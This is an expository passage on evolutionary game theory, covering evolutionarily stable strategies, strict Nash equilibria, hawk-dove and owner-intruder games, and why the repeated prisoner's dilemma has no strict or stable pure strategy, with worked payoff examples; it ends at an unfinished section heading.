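# Evolutionarily stable strategies and strict Nash equilibria in repeated games

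## What do evolutionary stability and strict equilibrium mean?

Evolutionary game theory studies which ways of behaving become common in a population when the success of each depends on what everyone else does. Its best-known concept is the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which, once common, earns more than any single alternative that is rare enough. A closely related concept from classical game theory is the strict Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is the only best reply to the others' strategies, so any player who deviates alone earns less. Although one concept comes from biology and the other from the study of rational choice, they lead to the same prediction in many simple games. This agreement is much harder to maintain when the same two players meet repeatedly, which is also when self-interested players are most likely to cooperate.

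### A game played by a population

Members of a large population meet in pairs at random. Each member plays a fixed strategy, and the payoffs determine which strategies spread. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Weibull, 1995) interprets these payoffs in two ways. In biology, a payoff is a contribution to reproductive success, so a strategy that earns more leaves more copies of itself. In social life, payoffs create pressure to imitate. People who try something new and do worse have a reason to go back to what everyone else does, so a stable strategy is a kind of convention.

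Neither reading requires anyone to think about the game. In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989), the biologist John Maynard Smith wrote that in the theory of animal contests "natural selection replaces reason". The biological reading also makes payoffs easier to compare. It is hard to say how a person weighs money against injury, but an animal's food and wounds can both be measured by their effect on its offspring, as Maynard Smith pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* (1974). John Nash had already sketched a population reading of equilibrium in a part of his doctoral thesis that stayed unpublished for decades. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) quotes the passage, in which players need no knowledge of the whole game and simply accumulate experience.

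The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. Both get R if both cooperate and P if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. A simple version is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b larger than c. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player earns:

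| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| Player defects | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Defecting saves the cost of 1 whatever the partner does. Two defectors nevertheless earn nothing, where two cooperators would have earned 2 each.

### Four conditions

Write u(y, x) for the payoff to a player who uses strategy y against a partner who uses x. A strategy x is in Nash equilibrium with itself if u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) for every alternative y, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. The equilibrium is strict if u(x, x) > u(y, x) for every y other than x, so that switching alone always lowers the player's payoff. In a single round of the donation game, defection is a strict equilibrium, because against a partner who defects a player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. So a strict equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome. In a coordination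 game that Weibull uses as an example, two players earn 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Both ways of matching are strict equilibria, even though the players earn less from the second.

Now suppose that nearly everyone plays x, the resident strategy, and that a small share ε of the population plays y, the mutant. A player of either kind meets a resident with probability 1 − ε and a mutant with probability ε. On average the residents therefore earn more than the mutants by

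(1 − ε) [u(x, x) − u(y, x)] + ε [u(x, y) − u(y, y)].

The strategy x is an ESS if, for every mutant y, this difference is positive whenever ε is below some positive level, called the invasion barrier against y. Weibull credits this form of the definition to Taylor and Jonker (1978).

For a rare mutant the first bracket settles the matter, because almost every meeting is with a resident. Only if the first bracket is exactly zero does the second one count. Hence the definition by a small mutant share is equivalent to the pair of conditions that Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, had given earlier:

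1. u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) for every y;
2. if u(x, x) = u(y, x) for some y other than x, then u(x, y) > u(y, y).

The second condition applies to neutral mutants, which earn exactly what the resident earns in the resident's population. Selection does not hold such a mutant back, so its numbers can grow by chance until mutants regularly meet one another. Maynard Smith and Price reasoned that the resident must then do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself. A strict equilibrium has no neutral mutants, so it is an ESS without needing the second condition.

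A neutrally stable strategy (NSS) meets a weaker condition that allows ties. Once common, it earns at least as much as any rare mutant. Its definition replaces "greater than" in the second ESS condition with "at least as great as". In a game where every payoff is the same, every strategy is neutrally stable but none is an ESS.

| Concept | Against the resident x | Further condition if y ties with x |
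|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) | none |
| NSS | u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) | u(x, y) ≥ u(y, y) |
| ESS | u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) | u(x, y) > u(y, y) |
| Strict Nash equilibrium | u(x, x) > u(y, x) | ties cannot occur |

Each line of the table implies the one above it. The ESS has two limits. It considers only one mutant at a time, which in effect assumes that mutations are so rare that the population always recovers from one before the next appears. And in a population of n individuals, the barrier must exceed 1/n to be useful, because the smallest possible invasion is a single individual. Weibull reports that in a game with finitely many pure strategies (ones that involve no randomising), an ESS has one positive barrier that works against every mutant, so a large enough population is safe from any one of them.

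### Maynard Smith, Price and a tie

Maynard Smith got the idea of stability against mutants from George Price, who submitted a manuscript to *Nature* in 1970 on why animals so seldom fight to the death. According to Sigmund, Maynard Smith thought the manuscript too long for the journal, worked out his own formal definition, and then discovered that Price had never published it. The two published a joint paper in 1973. Maynard Smith had already acknowledged his debt to Price in a 1972 book of essays, in a remark quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory*.

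Maynard Smith and Price's paper contains a small error involving a tie between two strategies, a kind of tie that occurs throughout the theory of repeated games. They simulated contests between five fighting strategies, 2,000 for each of the fifteen possible pairings. One strategy, Retaliator, fights by harmless convention but usually answers a dangerous attack in kind. Another, Mouse, also fights by convention but flees from a dangerous attack. Neither ever attacks first, so they behave identically when they meet, and the average payoff is 29.0 in all four combinations of Mouse and Retaliator. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an ESS because no other strategy does better against it, "though Mouse does equally well". This is wrong by the exact definition on the next page, because condition 2 would require 29.0 to be greater than 29.0. Among the five strategies, Retaliator is only neutrally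 stable. Sigmund remarks that Maynard Smith went on "confusing" the ESS with the more general Nash equilibrium for years afterwards.

Maynard Smith's 1982 book, *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, gave the subject its standard form. In the chapter *The basic model*, he admitted that in 1973 he had been unaware of many of the assumptions he was making. The book influenced work well beyond biology. In his foreword to Jörgen Weibull's 1995 textbook, the economist Ken Binmore credits it with turning game theorists away from ever more elaborate definitions of rationality, since insects can hardly be said to think. Weibull's textbook treats evolutionary stability and the equilibrium concepts of classical game theory in a single notation and proves how they relate to each other.

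### Meeting the same partner again

So far each pair plays one round and separates. In a repeated game the pair stays together for several rounds, and each player can respond to what the other has done. Weibull fits this into the population model by treating the whole repeated game as the game that a matched pair plays. Pairs are still matched at random, and each player's total payoff over all the rounds replaces u. He warns that games with no last round need special care.

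After each round, another follows with continuation probability δ. With δ = 0.9, a pair plays 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 rounds on average, but the number varies widely. One pair in ten stops after the first round, and about a third play more than ten. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, recall the standard argument about a game with a known last round. Nobody can punish a defection in that round, so both players defect there. The round before it then cannot influence the future either, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain ending blocks this argument. The same arithmetic describes an endless game in which players give each round nine tenths of the weight of the one before.

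A history is the full list of both players' past actions, seen from one player's side. There is one history before the first round (the empty one), four before the second and sixteen before the third. *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games* (Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2026) defines a strategy as a rule that determines which action to take for any previous history. The 21 possible histories in the first three rounds alone allow 2²¹ rules without randomness, or just over two million. Maynard Smith (1982) similarly defined a strategy as specifying what an individual will do "in any situation", which includes situations that never occur. A history is on the path if it occurs when everyone plays the resident strategy without mistakes, and off the path otherwise.

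Five strategies will come up repeatedly:

- Always defect: defects in every round.
- Always cooperate: cooperates in every round.
- Tit for tat: cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous action.
- Grim trigger: cooperates until the partner defects once, and from then on defects for good.
- Win-stay lose-shift: cooperates in the first round, repeats its own last action if that earned T or R, and switches if it earned P or S.

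*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter form of the last rule, in which a player cooperates if both players took the same action in the previous round and defects otherwise.

None of these strategies needs the whole history. Each can work from a state, a summary of the past on which it bases its next action, and one can draw it as a small machine that moves between states. Tit for tat has two, labelled here with the action it takes in each:

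```
                   partner defects
              ------------------------>
 start --> [C]                         [D]
              <------------------------
                  partner cooperates
```

If the partner cooperates while the machine is in C, or defects while it is in D, the machine stays in that state. Grim trigger is the same drawing without the lower arrow, so it never leaves D. Win-stay lose-shift keeps the upper arrow but returns from D to C only after the partner has defected too. The three machines follow the same rule in state C and differ only in what happens after a defection. If any two of them play each other without mistakes, neither ever reaches D.

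### Twenty against three

In a population where everyone plays tit for tat, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, two residents cooperate in every round and earn 2 each per round, or 20 each over the expected ten rounds. A mutant that always defects gets 3 in the first round, while its partner is still cooperating, and 0 in every later round, when both defect, for a total of 3. Compared with a resident, the mutant gains 1 point in the first round and loses 2 points in each of the expected nine later rounds.

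In general, the residents earn (b − c)/(1 − δ) and the mutant earns b, so tit for tat does better than this mutant whenever δ is greater than c/b. Here c/b is one third, well below the δ of 0.9. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while two defectors who meet earn 0. If defectors make up a share ε of the population, tit for tat averages 20(1 − ε) − ε and always defect averages 3(1 − ε). Tit for tat therefore does better as long as ε is below the invasion barrier of 17/18, or about 94 per cent.

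If these were the only two strategies, tit for tat would be a strict equilibrium and therefore an ESS. But a strict equilibrium must be the only best reply to itself among all possible strategies, and a player who always cooperates also earns 20 against tit for tat, so tit for tat is not strict. Mouse and Retaliator tie in the same way, but the repeated game has infinitely many strategies. This leaves open whether a strategy can be evolutionarily stable when some departures from it do not lower a player's payoff, and how the repeated game would have to change for every departure to lower it.

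## When does evolutionary stability require strictness in a game played once?

When members of a single population meet at random and play once, strictness guarantees evolutionary stability, but a strategy can also be stable without it. But if the two players in every meeting hold different roles, such as territory owner and intruder, an ESS must be a strict equilibrium, because mutants that behave differently in only one role never meet each other in that role.

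### The invasion barrier of a strict equilibrium

Let x be a strict equilibrium and y any mutant. Write L = u(x, x) − u(y, x) for what the mutant loses against a resident, and G = u(y, y) − u(x, y) for what it gains, compared with a resident, against another mutant. The residents' average lead over a share ε of mutants is then

(1 − ε)L − εG.

L is positive because x is strict. If G is zero or negative, the residents stay ahead at every mix of the two types. If G is positive, they stay ahead as long as ε is below

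L / (L + G),

which is a positive number. So there is a positive invasion barrier against every mutant, and x is an ESS.

For always defect in a population of tit for tat, L = 20 − 3 = 17 and G = 0 − (−1) = 1, which gives the barrier of 17/18 again. For tit for tat in a population of defectors, L = 1 and G = 17, so the barrier is only 1/18. If these are the only two strategies, defection is also strict, but tit for tat could displace it if its share of the population exceeds 5.6 per cent. In a single round of the donation game, by contrast, a cooperator among defectors has L = 1 and G = 2 − 3 = −1, so defectors earn more at any mix.

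Strictness requires the loss L to be positive but sets no minimum. Iqbal and Abbott (2026) point out in *Evolutionary stability and payoff equivalence in an Eisert–Wilkens–Lewenstein quantum game* that with infinitely many strategies, the losses can shrink towards zero, and there may be no single barrier that holds against every mutant.

### Stable without being strict

The standard example of an ESS that is not strict comes from the hawk-dove game, a model of animal conflict. Two animals want a resource worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove backs down from a hawk. Two doves each get half the value on average. Two hawks fight until one of them wins the resource and the other suffers an injury that costs C. With V = 2 and C = 4, a player earns:

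| | Against hawk | Against dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Suppose every resident plays hawk half the time. Against a resident, hawk earns ½ × (−1) + ½ × 2 = ½, and dove earns ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. A mutant therefore earns the same against a resident as another resident does, whatever mixture it plays, so the equilibrium is not strict.

Condition 2 of the ESS definition breaks all these ties in the residents' favour. A mutant that plays hawk with probability p earns 1 − 2p² against another mutant of the same type, while a resident earns 3/2 − 2p against that mutant. The resident therefore earns 2(p − ½)² more, which is positive for every p other than ½. Mutants that fight too often injure each other, and residents take advantage of mutants that fight too rarely.

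No strategy that randomises can be strict. It is a best reply to itself only if all the actions it uses earn the same against it, and then a player loses nothing by always choosing one of them. A pure ESS can also involve a tie. In a game with two options, A and B, suppose A earns 1 against A and 2 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 0 against B. In a population of A players, a B player does as well as everyone else until it meets another B player. Here L = 0 and G = −2, so the A players lead by 2ε, and A is an ESS. The lead is tiny while the mutants are rare. With 1 per cent of B players, it is 0.02. Against a strict equilibrium, even the first mutant trails by nearly the full loss L.

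The hawk-dove game has this form if the value of the prize, V, equals the cost of injury, C. A hawk and a dove then both earn 0 on average against a hawk, so hawk is stable only because it earns more against a dove than another dove would.

### Owners and intruders

In each of these examples, the resident survives a tie because it does better against mutants than they do against each other. Reinhard Selten showed in 1980 that roles can remove this protection. His paper, reprinted as *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (Selten, 1988), proves that an ESS must be pure if two opponents always have different roles, even if a player isn't certain of its opponent's role. For two-player games in which each player knows its own role, Weibull gives the stronger result that a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is a strict equilibrium.

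Suppose that two players are randomly assigned the roles of owner and intruder, with each player equally likely to get either role. A strategy is then a pair of rules, one for each role. Residents play x₁ as owners and x₂ as intruders. If their equilibrium is not strict, then in at least one role a different rule gives the same payoff against residents. Suppose that role is the intruder's, and that y₂ is a different rule that does as well as x₂ against an owner who plays x₁. Consider a mutant that plays x₁ as owner and y₂ as intruder.

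1. Against residents, the mutant earns what a resident earns. As owner it behaves identically, and as intruder it chooses the alternative that ties. Condition 2 must therefore decide.
2. When two mutants meet, one of them is the owner and plays x₁. Only the other plays y₂, so y₂ never meets y₂.
3. Put a resident in the place of one of these mutants. As owner, the resident plays x₁ against y₂, exactly as the mutant would. As intruder, it plays x₂ against x₁, which by assumption earns the same as y₂.
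4. The resident thus earns no more against the mutant than the mutant earns against itself. Condition 2 fails, and the resident strategy is not an ESS.

The alternative y₂ may help or hurt the owner who faces it, but it affects mutant owners and resident owners equally. The other half of the theorem follows from the argument about L. If each part of the pair is the only best reply to the other, any different pair does worse in at least one role. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, proves both halves line by line for two roles whose sets of actions may differ. The proof holds for a difference of any size between the roles, provided both players recognise it. In a repeated game, different histories can give two players different roles of this kind.

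The mixed ESS of the hawk-dove game is no longer evolutionarily stable when players can condition their actions on whether they are the owner or the intruder. If all residents play hawk half of the time in both roles, mutants that play hawk as owners and dove as intruders can invade. Against residents, the mutants earn ½, as residents do. When two mutants meet, the owner gets 2 and the intruder gets 0, an average of 1, while a resident averages ½ against a mutant.

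Geritz calls the mutants' rule Bourgeois, its usual name. Once common, it is strict, because an owner who gives way to a dove gets 1 instead of 2 and an intruder who fights a hawk gets −1 instead of 0. The opposite rule, in which intruders fight and owners give way, is called Paradoxical and is strict for the same reasons. Each rule resists invasion by the other as long as more than half the population follows it. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of a social spider that comes close to the Paradoxical rule. A spider driven out of its refuge runs into another web, whose owner runs off to a third, so one intrusion can set off a series of moves. Both rules are strict, so strictness does not explain why Bourgeois behaviour is far more common in nature.

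If the roles are the stronger and the weaker animal, the payoffs can rule out one of the conventions. Let the stronger animal win a fight with probability p. With V = 2 and C = 4, the convention "the stronger fights, the weaker gives way" is strict by Geritz's inequalities if p is above 1/3, and the opposite convention is strict if p is below 2/3. Between those values, a population could settle on either. Above 2/3, the stronger animal does better by fighting even when the convention is for it to give way.

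When V = C, hawk is an ESS in the game without roles, as explained above. With roles, an intruder that meets a hawk earns 0 whether it fights or gives way. Because of this tie, fighting in both roles is no longer evolutionarily stable, and neither is Bourgeois or its opposite. Geritz concludes that the game with roles has no ESS.

Finding out which role it has may also reduce an animal's payoff. In Geritz's model, an animal gives up γ to learn its role and then follows a rule such as Bourgeois. With V = 2 and C = 4, this strategy is stable only if γ is below ½, the amount an animal loses by ignoring its role. Geritz criticizes the model because a strong animal will be the stronger one in well over half of its contests.

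Where the roles have no effect on payoffs, they act as a shared random signal that determines which player fights and which yields. An arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring its signal. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that strict and symmetric correlated equilibria produce exactly the patterns of play that ESSs can produce in Selten's model.

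### A separate population for each role

Some roles are permanent or nearly so. A parasite never becomes a host, and buyers do not usually become sellers. Weibull models this case with a separate population for each role and draws one member of each for every meeting. Mutants in the same population therefore never meet each other. A mutant that earns the same payoff as the residents of its own population will continue to do so however common it becomes, as long as the other populations stay the same.

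Researchers have extended the ESS to this setting in several ways. Dubey, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games*, sort the proposals for two populations into three groups. If members of a population never play against each other, the definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | Where residents must earn more than rare mutants | Is strictness necessary? |
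|---|---|---|
| "And" | in both populations, when mutants enter both | no, but the strategies must be pure |
| "Sum" | in total over both populations | yes |
| "Or" | in at least one population with mutants | yes |

A short argument by Weibull shows that even the "or" definition, which looks much the weakest, implies strictness. If mutants differ from the residents in only one population, the residents can do better than the mutants only in that population, where their opponents are all residents. They must therefore do better than every possible mutant against resident opponents, which is the definition of a strict equilibrium. The "sum" definition, which Peter Taylor proposed in 1979, implies the "or" definition, and every strict equilibrium satisfies both.

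The argument does not apply to the "and" definition, which requires stability only against mutants that enter both populations together. A tie in one population is then allowed if the mutants in the other population break it, much as the B players broke their own tie with A.

According to Dubey and colleagues, Ross Cressman and others introduced the "or" form partly to allow for mixed strategies. It allows for them only when members of the same population also play each other, because a mutant can then meet another mutant.

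Strictness also matters in the replicator dynamics, where a strategy's share grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its payoff is above or below its population's average. Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) recall in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics Through Mutation* that, with several populations, the states to which these dynamics return after any small disturbance are exactly the strict equilibria. Many games have no strict equilibrium. In one of them, matching pennies, one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, and the populations circle around the mixed equilibrium without approaching it. Bauer and colleagues show that a small, steady rate of mutation can make some populations settle close to an equilibrium that is not strict.

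### Several mutants at once

Even without roles, strictness protects a strategy when different mutants appear together, which the ESS definition does not guarantee. In the hawk-dove game without roles, suppose 96 per cent of the population plays hawk half of the time, 1 per cent always plays hawk and 3 per cent always plays dove. The chance of meeting a hawk is then 0.48 + 0.01 = 0.49. The hawk mutants earn 0.53, the residents 0.52 and the dove mutants 0.51. The hawk mutants do better than the residents because the extra doves have lowered the chance of meeting a hawk to slightly below one half.

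The mutants earn 0.515 on average, less than the residents. Weibull shows that this must happen, because a small group of different mutants affects payoffs in the same way as a single mutant playing their average strategy, and an ESS beats any single mutant that is rare enough. At least one mutant in the group must therefore earn less than the residents, but another can earn more.

According to Cressman and Apaloo's handbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2016), an ESS remains stable under the replicator dynamics when several pure mutants enter. In the example, the hawk mutants increase until the chance of meeting a hawk is back at one half. All three types then earn the same, so selection no longer removes the mutants. The population returns to its original average behaviour, but with a different mix of strategies.

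A strict equilibrium beats each kind of mutant separately, so it also resists many kinds at once if their combined share is small. Nearly every meeting is then with a resident, and in those meetings each kind suffers its own loss L. In the game with roles, Bourgeois resists any mixture of mutants whose combined share is below one half. As long as Bourgeois players make up more than half of the population, an intruder is more likely to face a hawk than a dove and should give way, and an owner is more likely to face a dove and should fight. Every kind of mutant in the mixture therefore earns less than Bourgeois.

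*Evolutionary Stability Against Multiple Mutations* (Ghatak, Rao and Shaiju, 2012) characterizes the strategies with this property in games with finitely many pure strategies. An ESS has it exactly when no alternative that ties with the ESS does better than the ESS against any other strategy. It follows that a strategy that withstands any two mutants together withstands any number, and that no mixed strategy can do so. Strict equilibria have this property because nothing ties with them, but strictness is not necessary here either. A has the property in the game with A and B because it never earns less than B, and the paper gives a similar example.

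### The same strategy under two names

Strictness compares a strategy with every other strategy, so it depends on which strategies are available. Defection is strict in a single round of the donation game. Suppose players can defect with either the left hand or the right, with no change in payoffs. Left-handed and right-handed defectors earn the same against every partner, and every partner earns the same against both, so L and G are both zero for these two strategies. Neither is strict or even an ESS, although both are neutrally stable.

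Iqbal and Abbott study a less artificial case, a coordination game in which players act on linked quantum systems. One of the equilibria is strict, and therefore an ESS, when players may use only a limited set of moves. Allowing every possible move adds infinitely many with the same payoffs as the equilibrium move, so the equilibrium is no longer strict or an ESS. It becomes both again if all moves with identical payoffs are treated as one.

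Iqbal and Abbott stress that merging the duplicate moves is a modelling choice, because the moves remain physically different. Even without merging, the duplicates together resist every mutant outside their group. When the difference is cosmetic, such as the choice of hand, merging seems harmless, and we can infer little from the loss of strictness about how the population will behave.

Merging tit for tat with always cooperate would hide a real difference. The two strategies earn the same against each other, but always defect earns 3 against tit for tat and 30 against always cooperate. A population that drifts from tit for tat to always cooperate therefore becomes easier to exploit.

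### Strict but out of reach

When strategies vary continuously, like the size of a gift or the depth of a root, a strict equilibrium can be safe from invasion and still not be where evolution leads. Cressman and Apaloo illustrate this with a game in which each player chooses a number. A player who chooses v against a partner who chooses u earns

av² + buv,

where a and b are constants. If everyone chooses 0, a mutant v earns av² and the residents earn 0. So 0 is strict whenever a is negative.

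If a = −1 and b = 3, moving away from 0 lowers a player's payoff, but moving in the same direction as the partner brings a larger reward. Suppose an accident shifts the whole population to 0.1, where everyone earns 0.02. A mutant at 0.09, slightly closer to the strict equilibrium, earns 0.0189, while a mutant at 0.11 earns 0.0209 and spreads. Each such step takes the population further from 0, even though no mutant could have invaded a population at 0. With b = 1, residents at 0.1 earn nothing and a mutant at 0.09 earns 0.0009, so the population returns to 0. In general, small steps lead back to 0 only if 2a + b is negative.

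Ilan Eshel and Uzi Motro proposed a test in 1981 for whether selection moves a nearby population toward the equilibrium, and Eshel developed it in 1983. If the population's value is slightly below the equilibrium, selection should favour mutants with slightly higher values, and the reverse if it is slightly above. Day and Taylor (2003), in *Evolutionary dynamics and stability in discrete and continuous games*, call this property convergence stability, to distinguish it from resistance to rare mutants.

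They also explain why the distinction does not arise in games like hawk-dove, where a strategy is a set of probabilities for finitely many actions. A player's payoff there is a linear function of those probabilities, so if the ESS earns more than the shifted population, every small step towards the ESS also raises the payoff, in proportion to its length. In the number game the payoff function is curved, so a small step and a full jump can have opposite effects. With a = −1 and b = 1.5, a population at 0.1 earns 0.005. A mutant at 0.09 earns 0.0054 and can invade, while a mutant that jumps to 0 earns nothing and cannot.

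A population can also approach a point that is not a strict equilibrium. With a = 1 and b = −3, the population moves to 0 in small steps, but mutants on either side of 0 then earn more than the residents. In Cressman and Apaloo's analysis, the population then splits into two groups that move to opposite ends of the available range.

The relevant test depends on how large mutations are. For mutations of small effect on a single trait, Eshel, Motro and Sansone (1997) prove in *Continuous stability and evolutionary convergence* that long-term stability is equivalent to "continuous stability", which combines strictness with convergence by small steps. Continuous stability is not enough if very different strategies can compete at the same time. *On the Dynamic Foundation of Evolutionary Stability in Continuous Models* shows that none of the earlier static conditions for continuous strategies,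 including the ESS, guarantees stability under the standard evolutionary dynamics.

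## Why is no strategy strict in the repeated prisoner's dilemma?

No strategy is strict in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a strategy must specify a move after every possible history, but two players go through only one history. Strategies that differ only after histories that never occur therefore earn the same payoff. These ties also prevent any pure strategy from being an ESS, and mixed strategies are not ESSs either.

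### Histories that never occur

Suppose everyone plays the same pure strategy x and nobody makes mistakes. When two players meet, they start from the same empty history, so they take the same action in the first round. They then see the same history as each other, so they also act alike in the second round and every later round. Sixteen histories are possible before the third round, but two players using x only see one of them.

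Let y be a mutant that agrees with x on the path but prescribes a different action after some history off the path. When a mutant meets a resident, both take the action that x prescribes in the first round. This keeps them on the path, where their rules agree again, so they never arrive at the history where the rules differ. Two mutants who meet stay on the path for the same reason. All four payoffs are therefore equal:

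u(x, x) = u(y, x) = u(x, y) = u(y, y).

A mutant earns as much against a resident as another resident does, so x is not strict. It is not an ESS either, because the last two payoffs are also equal and condition 2 therefore fails. In the hawk-dove game, residents earn more than a neutral mutant once mutants start to meet each other, but here mutants behave just like residents no matter how often they meet.

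The argument does not depend on the payoffs. *Evolutionary Equilibria* (Bendor and Swistak, 1998) applies it to every repeated game in which players see each other's actions without error, as long as there is some chance of a second round.

Merging equivalent strategies removed the tie between left-handed and right-handed defectors, but it removes only some of the ties here. Of the 21 possible histories in the first three rounds, 14 include an action that the player's own rule forbids. Changing the rule after those histories makes no difference against any partner, so strategies that differ only there can be merged. Of the remaining seven histories, one for each thing the partner could have done so far, three are on the path and four are not. A mutant can change its action after any combination of those four, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 neutral mutants in the first three rounds alone. Each of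 them behaves differently from the resident against some partner, so it can't be merged with the resident.

Bendor and Swistak point out that people who imitate a successful player see only the player's moves and have to guess the rule that produced them. Infinitely many rules fit the same moves, so an imitator can easily adopt a neutral mutant by mistake.

### How tit for tat passed a weaker test

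In 1981, Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton argued that tit for tat is evolutionarily stable if the two players are likely enough to meet again. They correctly showed that no single mutant could earn more than the residents. This satisfies condition 1, which still allows a mutant to earn as much as the residents.

Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, gives the requirement that Axelrod and Hamilton found. Tit for tat passes if δ is at least as large as both

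(T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

The first fraction comes from a mutant that always defects, and the second from one that alternates between defecting and cooperating. Because tit for tat responds only to the previous round, no mutant can do better against it than the best of constant defection, alternation and constant cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, both fractions are one third. At δ = 0.9, the alternator earns 11.1 against tit for tat, which is more than a constant defector earns but much less than the residents' 20.

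No strategy earns more than 20, but many earn exactly 20. Bendor and Swistak note that every "nice" strategy, meaning one that never defects first, is a neutral mutant of tit for tat. Always cooperate, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift and tit for two tats are all nice. Tit for two tats defects only if the partner defected in both of the last two rounds, and Reinhard Selten and Peter Hammerstein used it in 1984 to show a gap in the argument for tit for tat. When players of tit for two tats enter the population, everyone still cooperates and all scores stay equal, so selection does not remove the newcomers.

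*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* credits Selten and Hammerstein with the general result that the game has no ESS. Bendor and Swistak cite them only for the narrower point about tit for tat.

At δ = 0.9, tit for tat is neutrally stable. Any defection against it loses more than it gains, so a mutant can match its payoff only by always cooperating with tit-for-tat players. Such mutants also cooperate with each other, so they earn 20 against each other as well.

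### Always defect is not an ESS either

Many writers call always defect an ESS of the repeated game, probably because defection is strict in a single round. Brembs writes that it is "obviously" still an ESS against single cooperating mutants, and two sentences later that no strategy in the repeated game is evolutionarily stable. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns only mutants that cooperate. Always defect does strictly better than any mutant that ever cooperates with it, because the mutant loses 1 in each round it cooperates and never gets anything back.

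But some mutants differ from always defect and still never cooperate with it. Suspicious tit for tat, for example, defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous action, so it defects in every round against always defect and against itself. Both strategies therefore earn 0 against either one, which makes always defect only neutrally stable. Tit for tat is also neutrally stable, although residents earn 20 in a population of tit for tat and 0 in a population of always defect.

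### A third strategy breaks the tie

When a mutant only ties with the resident, selection does not remove it but does not favor it either. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that for any pure resident strategy, there is a neutral mutant that earns strictly more than the resident if a suitable third strategy is also present.

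Brembs illustrates this with tit for tat as the resident, tit for two tats as the neutral mutant and suspicious tit for tat as the third strategy. With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.9, the row player earns:

| | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 20 | 20 | 8.9 |
| Tit for two tats | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 11.1 | 21 | 0 |

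When a tit-for-tat player meets a suspicious tit-for-tat player, the suspicious player defects in the first round while the other cooperates. Each then copies the other's previous move, so they take turns defecting. The tit-for-tat player gets −1, 3, −1, 3 and so on, worth 8.9 in total. A tit-for-two-tats player ignores the first defection and keeps cooperating. The suspicious player copies this cooperation from the second round onwards, so the tit-for-two-tats player earns −1 + 18 = 17.

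If suspicious players make up 1 per cent of the population, tit for two tats earns about 0.08 more on average than tit for tat. This lead does not depend on how rare tit for two tats is, so selection favours it from the first mutant onward, and it does not need luck to spread.

The advantage lasts only while suspicious players are around, and they do badly in a population of tit for tat, earning 11.1 where residents earn 20. Brembs therefore assumes that new mutations keep replacing them. The advantage also depends on which other mutants are present. Against a constant defector, tit for tat loses 1 and tit for two tats loses 1.9, because the defector can exploit tit for two tats for another round. If constant defectors are more than about nine times as common as suspicious players, tit for tat earns more than tit for two tats. The theorem guarantees that some combination of mutants can displace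 the resident, but not that tit for tat will lose to a more forgiving strategy in every population. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) accordingly describes it as a result about heterogeneous mutants.

The same strategies can undermine always defect. This time suspicious tit for tat is the neutral mutant, and a few players use tit for two tats. A constant defector exploits those few players for two rounds and then gets nothing, for a total of 5.7. A suspicious player exploits them only in the first round and then cooperates with them, for a total of 21.

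One can build such a combination for any pure resident x:

1. Choose a third strategy z that takes the opposite action from x in the first round. A player of x who meets it is then in a history that two residents never reach. There x prescribes some action for the second round.
2. Let z defect in the second round. If its partner takes the action that x prescribes, z goes on defecting for good. If the partner takes the other action, z cooperates for good.
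3. Choose a neutral mutant that behaves like x on the path, but takes the other action in this one situation and defects from then on.

Against z, the mutant gives up at most 1 in the second round. It then gets 3 in every later round, while a player of x gets nothing in those rounds. With δ = 0.9, the later payoffs are worth 27 when discounted to the second round. The mutant earns the same as x in every other pairing, so even a small number of z players gives it a higher average payoff than x.

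Brembs reports that Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem holds for every δ above the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). In the donation game both fractions equal c/b, which is one third here. The tie arises at any δ above zero, but the theorem requires a higher δ because the third strategy has to reward a player in later rounds for accepting a loss now, and these rewards are worth little if the pair is likely to separate.

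With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), the theorem applies when the probability of another round is above one third, while tit for tat meets Axelrod and Hamilton's condition for stability only when that probability is at least two thirds. The theorem therefore covers the whole range in which they considered tit for tat stable.

### Randomising does not help

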